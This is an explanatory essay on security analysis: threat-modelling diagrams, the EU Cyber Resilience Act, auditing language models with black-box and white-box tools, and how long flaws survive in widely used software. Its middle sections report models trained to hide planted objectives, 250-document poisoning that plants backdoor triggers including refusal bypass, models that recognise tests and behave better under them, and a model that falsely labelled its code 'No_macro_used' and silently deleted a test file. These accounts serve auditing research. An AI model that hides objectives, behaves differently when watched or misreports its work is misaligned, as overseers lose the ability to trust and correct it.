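ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in an AI customer-support feature. On the larger application, which had 63 vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA covered 46 when it had only the diagram. It covered 54 with some of the project's documentation, which evidently contained useful information that the diagram did not, and 58 when the researchers combined two runs.

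The scoring behind the 65 was generous. A vulnerability counted as covered if any threat on the list described it or the condition that made it possible, and extra threats carried no penalty. A long enough list of general warnings could therefore score well and still leave a developer with hundreds of things to check. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce that risk.

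Other results are less encouraging. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) had eight language models sort threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Sorting threats is only a small part of threat modelling, so a model that does it poorly may not be poor at finding threats.

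### When the diagram no longer matches the code

Suppose the web shop makes its checkout use the stored total, then adds a phone app a year later. The app sends payments through a new program that takes the amount from the phone, which brings the flaw back, but nobody updates the diagram. The old diagram is now worse than none, because a reviewer who relies on it will conclude that the flaw is still fixed and so have a reason to stop looking.

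Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006), in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security*, looked for mismatches between data flow diagrams and code at Microsoft, where one large project had more than 1,400 diagrams. They found that a diagram often showed how its author thought the system worked. Their tool derives a second diagram from the compiled program and compares it with the original.

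Even the diagram for Minesweeper, a simple game that came with Windows, left out two routes by which data could enter: the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings, and Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls. The threat model for a program that looks up internet addresses listed program files that no longer existed. The tool produced a rough new diagram within minutes. An unexpected arrow on it led the researchers to a function whose documentation advised against using it because of its security weaknesses, and the developers agreed to deal with it.

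Comparing the diagram with the code still requires people who know the system. For part of an operating system, the tool's first attempts found 11 matches, 44 items missing from the diagram and 30 missing from the code. The researchers learned from the developers that most mismatches came from how the tool had grouped functions or how much detail the diagram contained. The three systems show that diagrams can drift from the code, but they are too few to show how often.

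Language models may make it easier to redraw diagrams whenever the code changes. *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code using Reverse Engineering* (2025) describes a partly automated method for generating them with language models. The simpler diagrams were good, but the most complex ones sometimes contained logical errors. This is a serious limitation because people need diagrams most for complex systems.

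### What even an accurate diagram leaves out

Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) argue in *Security Threat Modeling* that the notation itself is too simple. People use trust boundaries to mean at least three things: different levels of privilege, places an attacker can't reach, or machines on the same network. If the web shop's team assumes attackers can't get inside its boundary, it may never ask what a dishonest warehouse worker could do to the orders database.

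The arrows have only short labels, which don't show how sensitive the data is or whether a program will treat it as a command. In an SQL injection attack, for example, someone types database commands into an ordinary form and the database runs them. The shop's diagram would show that attack and a legitimate shopping basket as the same arrow.

Diagrams also leave out the machines each part runs on and the lower layers a system depends on, such as the software that encrypts its connections. Sion and colleagues warn that this information often stays in the heads of the people who held the threat modelling session, so it can be misinterpreted or forgotten. They want a richer notation but accept that it would be harder to learn, while almost anyone can help with a simple drawing. The reviewer in Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday* recommends their paper but objects to its question of whether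 data flow diagrams are "enough", since different teams need different things from them.

### The EU's documentation requirement

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to document how the parts of their products fit together. It covers most software and hardware that connects to other devices or networks. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and from that date a manufacturer must prepare technical documentation before selling a new product in the EU. Older products come under these rules only if the manufacturer substantially changes them after that date.

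The documentation must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and describe its architecture, including how the software components build on or feed into one another. It must include drawings where applicable, but the Act does not prescribe data flow diagrams or STRIDE. Manufacturers must also update the documentation where appropriate for at least as long as they support the product, which should reduce drift if authorities enforce it. They must show it to authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so a product can meet the requirement and still be a black box to its customers.

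## Experiments: does looking inside a language model find more than questioning it?

A data flow diagram shows a language model as a single process with arrows going in and out. Reviewers can't draw a more detailed diagram because nobody designed the model's inner workings. They can question the model and study its answers, or they can analyse its weights and activations. To compare the two approaches, researchers have recently planted secrets in models and measured which investigators find them.

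### What an auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for looking inside the model in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish three main kinds of access. Black-box access allows only queries, while white-box access also lets an auditor read the model's weights and activations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers records of how the developer made and uses the model, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor may have these records with or without the weights. Some access falls between black-box and white-box, such as a service that reveals how probable the model considered each word.

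As in ordinary software, questions alone tend to miss failures that need an unusual input. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes the search for these failures more efficient. For example, a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. To learn how each number affects an image classifier's answer, an outsider has to change them slightly, one at a time, which takes about 3,072 queries. An auditor with the weights can get the same information from one calculation, called a gradient, and use it to change the picture so that the classifier is more likely to make an error.

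Gradients are harder to use on text, because an auditor can't change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but add that several of the most effective attacks on closed models came from white-box searches on open models.

Further training can bring out abilities that a developer has suppressed. A model may refuse to explain how to commit a crime but still contain the knowledge, and training it on a few new examples can undo the refusals. An auditor who tries this learns what someone who stole the weights could do.

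Casper and colleagues also discuss a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor without access to the model's internals can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but only for the questions the auditor thought to ask. An auditor with access to the activations can train a simple classifier on them to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifiers the auditor tries all fail, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than matching answers, although a better classifier might still succeed.

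Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor could run analyses through a restricted connection or work at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper reviews techniques and doesn't compare auditors who had different access to the same model, so it can't show whether Google was right.

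### Neuron coverage

An early attempt to use white-box access came from ordinary software testing, where code coverage shows which parts of a program the tests have run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an equivalent for neural networks, called neuron coverage:

```
                    neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold
neuron coverage  =  ----------------------------------------------------------

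all neurons
```

If a network has 1,000 neurons and a set of test pictures activates 620 of them strongly enough, the set's coverage is 62%. DeepXplore alters pictures to raise coverage and to find ones on which several similar networks disagree. It treats disagreement as the sign of an error, as the Csmith tests of C compilers did. On average, the altered pictures achieved 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of random ones. Retraining the networks on them improved accuracy by up to 3%.

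High coverage is useful only if it goes with finding more errors. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked this on eight networks that classified pictures or steered a car. They modified two standard attacks so the altered pictures would activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of tests. Only two of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal, though they don't call it useless.

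A likely reason is that a single neuron can contribute to many different answers, so activating it once leaves most of what it does untested. A program's work is divided more clearly among its lines of code, and a test can't expose a bug in a line it doesn't run.

Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) find in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a leading one breaks basic rules of coverage, such as that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests shouldn't affect it.

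### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers plant a secret in a model and ask people who don't know the secret to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one with four teams in 2025. They based the secret on the known biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit those biases, then trained it not to reveal this objective. The auditing techniques included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

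According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's account says they succeeded largely because they had samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This outside-the-box access therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, although four teams are too few to separate the effects of access and skill. The data was also an unusually good place to look, because the researchers had used it to plant the objective.

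People know the answer after playing the game once, but AI agents can start afresh for every run, so Anthropic had them replay it in July 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early idea. Running many of them in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

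Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further checks. The agents' success rates may be lower on a new problem, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing them.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

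AuditBench, published in February 2026, made the comparison on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours. One model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. A third appeared to solve impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code.

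The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. Questioning revealed the behaviour in many of these copies, so the researchers trained them again to hide it. The milder version of this training used examples of evasive answers, and the tougher version also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

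The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens of investigation, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

Three of the black-box tools gave the investigator different ways to prompt the target. With prefilling, the investigator wrote the first words of the target's answer and let the target continue. With user sampling, it made the target write the user's next message. With text completion, it gave the target raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

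| Tool added to plain chat | Runs in which the investigator found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Honesty steering, which adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's activations, was the worst of five white-box tools. A second steering tool used a pattern associated with confessing. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as "government regulation". An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens shows which words the model seems likely to output, partway through its calculations.

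How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training. After the tougher secrecy training, they did worse than plain chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

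The success of the best black-box tools also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because they had learned the behaviour in a similar way. On models trained on conversations and given the tougher secrecy training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

AuditBench thus gives Google's position some support, since varied questions did better than reading activations. But the two approaches used different prompts. Three of the white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the assisted tools could generate new prompts from the investigator's hints. If a behaviour appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, the activations may show no sign of it until someone makes that claim. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour. With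 assisted user sampling, the target model wrote messages from supposed Anthropic staff, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Evidence that the investigator couldn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't lead the investigator to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never tried unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's answer, it often supplied words that the target would probably have produced anyway. The assisted versions worked better partly because they didn't rely on the investigator to think of good prompts.

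Other tools hindered the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false confessions. It also did slightly worse with reports from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations, than with plain chat. After reading the reports, it asked the target about a third as many questions as with plain chat.

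The investigator still had trouble turning clues into the right hypothesis. On the model that cheated at programming problems, the sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and never tested for the cheating. The investigator had the same trouble with black-box evidence. Petri's reports clearly described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

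A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one run out of 16 with plain chat, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Even on this model, two of the assisted black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successful runs each.

A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that current interpretability tools such as activation oracles still don't give AI investigators clear gains. It describes the problem as open and says that either the tools or the way agents use them may have to change.

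### How far these results apply

In AuditBench, the planted behaviours may have been easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops throughout training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about auditing games in general, because results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model. AuditBench's main results all come from copies of one model, and the investigator was not penalised for wrong guesses.

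The winning "black-box" tools need more access than a public chat window gives. A member of the public can't write the start of the model's answer, make the model write the user's messages or remove the conversation format. An outside customer is closer to the investigator with plain chat, which missed the behaviour in almost two-thirds of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

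Researchers are also trying to use white-box access to adjust a model's parameters, rather than just read its activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a suspect model a little further on a small, fixed set of examples, while changing only a limited number of its parameters. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them. The researchers have not yet compared the method with other ways of auditing.

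### Glitch tokens

Inspection has clearly succeeded in finding one kind of flaw that nobody planted, the "glitch" token. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, which developers usually build separately from the model and from a smaller collection of text. Sometimes a string on the list hardly ever appears in the model's own training text, so the model barely learns to use that token. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Glitch tokens can make a model produce nonsense, and attackers might be able to use them to get around its safeguards.

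Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out what these tokens should look like in the weights. Each token has its own row of numbers, which the model looks up when the token appears in its input. During training, many developers shrink all the weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. The rows for common tokens keep receiving other updates, but the row for a token that never appears only shrinks, or stays close to its small starting values. Land and Bartolo therefore ranked the rows by size and picked out the smallest 2%. (Some models use the same rows for input and output, and there they looked for rows that resembled those of tokens known to be unused.)

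They then tested each suspect token with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a suspect as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

To see how many glitch tokens this selection missed, they ran the same test on all 49,575 suitable tokens of one model, OLMo, and confirmed 191. The 993 tokens chosen from the weights included 175 of these, or 92%. A random choice of 993 would have included about four.

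Results from other models also fit the explanation. GPT-J uses the same token list as GPT-2 but was trained on different text, and it had 200 confirmed glitch tokens, while two versions of GPT-2 had 49 and 67. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its token list from the same collection of text they used to train it, had ten.

The method worked because Land and Bartolo knew exactly what trace this flaw would leave. An outsider with the token list and the output probabilities could also have found the glitch tokens by testing every token, since 50,000 tests aren't many. But if a flaw appeared only when two particular tokens came in a row, the outsider would have about 2.5 billion pairs to test. Inspection would then have a much larger advantage if the flaw left a recognisable trace, but nobody has shown that it would.

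### A trigger from 250 documents

An attacker can plant a trigger without training the model, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack required surprisingly few documents.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Poisoned text made up about one in every 620,000 of the largest model's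 training tokens.

The models produced gibberish when given the trigger and coherent text otherwise, so ordinary use would have revealed the attack only if somebody happened to type the trigger. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. When the researchers tried similar phrases, the model almost always continued in English. A tester who came close to the trigger would therefore rarely get a hint to keep trying, unlike a fuzzer that can guess a number one byte at a time.

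Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training in which models learn to refuse harmful requests. These models refused as usual but complied when the request included the trigger. They did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models, so a customer comparing scores would have had no reason to suspect them.

None of these experiments tested whether interpretability would have found the trigger. Someone with access to the training data might well have found it, since a search for strings of random tokens should turn up the poisoned documents. But an attacker could choose less conspicuous text, and Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned a response that never appeared in its training data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. They didn't check whether triggers planted early would survive the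 training that turns a raw model into a finished product.

### Audits before release

Some developers now use both approaches on their own models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the behavioural part of its audit in a blind game. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results.

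The researcher classified all five correctly without looking at activations, but the automated agent's reports flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This was an easy version of the problem, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

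A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety, describes looking for such recognition in the model's activations. The main tool, an activation verbalizer, is similar to AuditBench's activation oracle and produces a short description of the activations in words.

In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, mostly without any hint of this in its written text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Anthropic found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from its staff's ordinary use of the model. The percentages are rough because the verbalizer can invent details and a second method of reading the activations agreed with it only weakly.

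To find out whether this recognition affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the related patterns in an early version of the model and repeated the audits. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing random patterns had smaller effects, or effects that Anthropic could not distinguish from chance. An audit of behaviour alone would therefore have made that version look somewhat safer than it was.

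The system card also describes individual cases from training, including one in which the model was told not to use macros (small built-in scripts). It used them anyway and added an unused variable called `No_macro_used`, set to "True". Anyone who read the code could have seen the false label. The verbalizer added a possible motive by describing the label as a signal to an automated checker. Anthropic did not test whether the activations the verbalizer was describing had caused the model to write the label.

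In another case, the model deleted a test file and didn't mention this in its final report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading at about a tenth of the tokens, although the model's text never did. The sparse autoencoders showed that the model was breaking a rule, but gave no sign that it was considering a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer here, and suspects that its autoencoders were too small to have learned the relevant feature. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so there was no known answer to check either tool against.

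## Observation: how long flaws stay in widely used software

Nobody plants the flaws in ordinary software, so researchers have no list of them either. They must wait until someone finds a flaw and then work out how long it had been there. The results roughly show how quickly programmers, testers and users notice flaws in code that anyone can read.

### How to date a flaw

Most projects keep their code in a version control system, which stores every change as a dated "commit". To date a flaw, a researcher starts from the commit that fixed it and works back to the one that introduced it. A standard command, `git blame`, shows which commit last changed each line.

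The last commit to change a line may not be the one that introduced the flaw. Suppose one programmer wrote a faulty length check in 2012, another renamed a variable on the same line in 2020, and a third fixed the check in 2026. The command returns the 2020 commit, so a 14-year-old flaw looks six years old. If the fix adds a check that was missing, there is no faulty line to look up. Some flaws don't have a single starting date. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that it takes at least four commits on average to introduce one.

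In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues get around this by averaging. Their program traces the lines that a fix removed, and the lines next to those it added, to earlier commits. It then averages the dates of those commits, weighting each by the number of lines traced to it. If three lines trace to a commit from 2012 and one to a commit from 2020, the estimate is (3 × 2012 + 2020) / 4 = 2014.

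The researchers tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced by hand. It overestimated the flaws' age by 117 days on average, while an earlier method that took the most recent commit underestimated it by 347 days. Estimates for single flaws could still be wrong by years, so they report only averages over at least 20 flaws.

No dating method can correct for flaws that nobody has found. If people find eight of a program's ten flaws within a year and never find the other two, the calculated average lifetime is less than a year. A thorough new search can make the record look worse, because it adds old flaws that earlier searches missed.

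### OpenBSD's old code

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) examined 140 vulnerabilities reported in it between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 (62%) were present in the first version studied. At least 61% of the code in the last version also came from that first version, so the old code's share of the flaws was about the same as its share of the code. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

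Reports of old flaws in OpenBSD fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to these reports and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, leaving about 42 still to find. The expected wait between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42. Rescorla had earlier found no convincing decline in three of four other operating systems, and had questioned whether finding flaws improves software much.

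Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so part of the decline could come from a loss of interest. Differences in attention may also explain why some versions look worse than others. The code added or changed in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, five times the average, but it included encryption software that probably attracted more scrutiny.

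In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. The bug was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but a count of reported flaws could not have included it.

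### A quiet period after release

Software engineers expect bug reports to come fastest just after a release, when the easy bugs are still there. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found a different pattern for vulnerabilities. The study compared the wait for the first publicly reported vulnerability with the wait between the first and the second in 700 releases of 38 popular programs.

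The wait from release to the first report was longer than the wait from the first report to the second for 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. If reports arrived at a steady rate, this would happen about half the time. The median wait for the first report was 110 days.

Clark and colleagues think that attackers need this quiet period to get to know a new program. The first flaw reported was rarely new and easy to find, since 77% of these flaws also affected earlier versions. Code carried over from an earlier version shortened the quiet period, perhaps because attackers already knew it. The researchers also suggest that a first discovery may attract other people to the same program. The quiet period may also occur because few people search a new release for flaws until it has many users.

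If familiarity is the main reason, being hard to learn might give an opaque component some protection, but only for a time. The data don't show that withholding source code extends that time. The median wait for the first flaw was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed ones. Including releases that shipped with an already public flaw cut the medians to 89 and 60 days.

### Lifetimes in eleven projects

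Alexopoulos and colleagues applied their dating method to 5,914 published vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, all written mainly in C or C++. The average lifetime was just over four years and the median about three, but lifetimes varied widely between projects.

| Project | What it does | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser, the basis of Google Chrome | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
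| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | Encrypts internet connections | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| PHP | Language for building websites | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Tcpdump | Displays network traffic | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, which means that a flaw's chance of being fixed in the next year doesn't depend on its age. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, that chance is about 22%, and about 9% of flaws last more than ten years. These percentages apply only to flaws that somebody eventually found, and the curve fits well only up to about 14 years.

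The average age of flaws when they were fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think programmers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. If programmers had instead been adding fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, old flaws should have made up a growing share of the fixes and changed the shape of the distribution of ages, which stayed exponential.

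The researchers also found that vulnerable code was younger than the average code in the same project, and that in Chromium the gap was growing. This is a more hopeful sign, since the oldest parts may have had few flaws left. Another possible explanation is that nobody was searching those parts, although the researchers doubted that people search old and very old code very differently.

Fuzzing did not noticeably shorten the lifetimes of flaws. Open-source projects began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016, and these tools are best at finding memory flaws. If they were finding and removing old flaws, the average age of memory flaws should have jumped and then dropped. In Linux, it followed the same trend as the age of other flaws.

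One reason may be that fuzzing a large program is never finished. A researcher who fuzzed Linux's USB code reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different tool later found more. Another reason is that most of the roughly 3,000 bugs that one Linux fuzzer helped fix never received an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, so the study didn't count them. Fuzzing could have kept many flaws from lasting long without improving this average.

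### Complexity as a warning sign

If the argument against opaque components is right, code that is harder to follow should also have more flaws. Shin, Meneely and colleagues tested this in 2011 on Firefox and the Linux kernel that Red Hat distributes. For each file, they calculated 28 measures covering the code's complexity, such as how many decisions it contains, as well as how often the file had changed and how many developers had worked on it.

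In both projects, 24 of the 28 measures differed between files with known vulnerabilities and files without. Models that combined all three kinds of measure identified more than 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the rest.

Even so, most warnings would be false in a project with few vulnerable files. If 30 files out of 1,000 are vulnerable, a model at those limits flags 24 of them, along with about 240 files that are not. Compared with choosing files at random, the models would have cut the number of files to inspect by over 71%, but the number of lines by only just over 28%, because the flagged files tended to be long. A long file has more room for flaws however clear it is, so the result supports the argument less than it first seems to. Complexity still helps in deciding which files to inspect first.

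Ozment and Schechter had tried a simpler predictor of vulnerabilities, the amount of code changed in each OpenBSD version. Versions with more changed code tended to have more vulnerabilities, but the link was not statistically significant with only eight versions.

### Open and closed software compared

Also in 2011, Guido Schryen compared published vulnerabilities in 17 widely used open-source and closed-source programs, including browsers, web servers and operating systems. He found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people disclosed vulnerabilities. How well a vendor patched them depended more on its policy than on whether the code was open.

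That is roughly what Anderson's model predicts when secrecy hinders attackers and defenders equally. But counts of published flaws are weak evidence for the model, partly because, as Alexopoulos and colleagues note, vendors of closed software are more likely to fix a flaw without telling anyone.

Researchers can't trace commits in closed code, but they can check which released versions a flaw affects. Clark and colleagues did this for Windows Vista and found that 61% of its vulnerabilities came from earlier versions of Windows. Many of those dated back to Windows 2000, which Microsoft had released seven years before Vista. Flaws can last for years in closed software too, but outsiders can't calculate their average lifetime as reliably as they can for Linux or Firefox.

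### Old flaws found in 2026

AI models found many old flaws in 2026, several of them in software that most people rely on without knowing it.

PHP, which has one of the longest lifetimes in the table, runs on nearly 70% of websites. In October, governments from the US to Japan warned about two critical flaws in it, and some sites, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline until they could install the fix. According to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), the flaws had existed for decades and let an attacker take over a web server without a password. An OpenAI model helped researchers find one of them. Exploiting the flaws took a very complicated series of steps, which may be one reason they lasted so long.

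EPICS is control software for scientific machines such as particle accelerators. The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on four flaws that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. An AI system that started with no knowledge of EPICS found them in three hours and 49 minutes. Krell thinks the flaws lasted because security researchers concentrated on famous products, as learning an unfamiliar one used to take months. Laboratories also avoid updates, since rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments. Krell's company sells security services, but his explanation is plausible for software with few users outside physics.

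Far more people read Linux's source code, and models found old flaws there too. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran a short script that went through the kernel's source files one at a time and told the model each time that the bug was probably in that file. One flaw the model found let an attacker use two computers together to read private memory over the network. Finding it required a detailed understanding of a file-sharing protocol.

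*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI announced a much larger set of finds. About a third of those issues were already under public discussion, so not all of them were new discoveries.

In an online discussion, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek commented on the 23-year-old flaw and explained how AI agents differ from older tools. According to InfoQ (2026), he said that programs that scan code for suspicious patterns produce long lists of possible bugs, which people must check at great expense. Fuzzers produce crashes without explaining them, and developers may leave those crashes unresolved for months. An AI agent, he said, can suspect a flaw, test the suspicion, and describe how an attacker would reach it.

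### Why nobody noticed the firmware flaw

The best-documented of these finds is in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the flaw to April 2008. In November 2010 it spread to newer code for IPv6, a later version of the internet's addressing system. An attacker on the network could use the flaw to run code on a machine starting up over that network. In a laboratory test, Google used it to start an unapproved operating system even though Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was on.

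*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes the mistake. The firmware copies each incoming network error message into a 504-byte space, and a long message can arrive in several pieces. When the total exceeds 504 bytes, the code should copy only as much as still fits, but it copies the excess instead.

Suppose a piece of 400 bytes arrives, followed by one of 300. After the first piece, there is room for 104 more bytes, but the code copies 196, the number of bytes by which the total exceeds the limit. The last 92 bytes overwrite whatever the firmware has stored next to that space.

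Ordinary error messages are short enough to fit, so years of normal use would not reveal the problem. Even a tester who sent a message that was too long might miss it. Given a single piece of 600 bytes, the code would copy only the 96 excess bytes, which fit, so the message would be incomplete but nothing would crash. A second mistake, in how the code calculates where to put the next piece, has no effect until a third piece arrives.

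To trigger the flaw, a fuzzer would need to start a network boot and, during the short time when the machine accepts an error message, send one that is long enough and split into the right number of pieces. A reviewer would see that the code checked the length, and might not work through the arithmetic for a case that never normally occurs. Anthropic's model examined how the loop would handle an abnormally large message.

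According to Faisal, programmers had revised this code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. The security company Quarkslab had also studied EDK II's IPv6 networking code and published nine other flaws in January 2024. But The Hacker News reports that the package containing the flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026 the project ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention.

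The project merged a fix in October 2026, and a study of code lifetimes would count the flaw as ending then. Server owners remain at risk for longer, because each manufacturer has to build and distribute its own update. According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), this could take months.

### Are enough people looking?

All of this code was public, and anyone could have found the flaws years earlier. That seems to contradict the programmer Eric Raymond's claim in his late-1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

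Raymond meant that if a program has enough testers and developers, somebody will quickly understand almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. This works best for problems that users run into, and most users don't run into security flaws or look for them.

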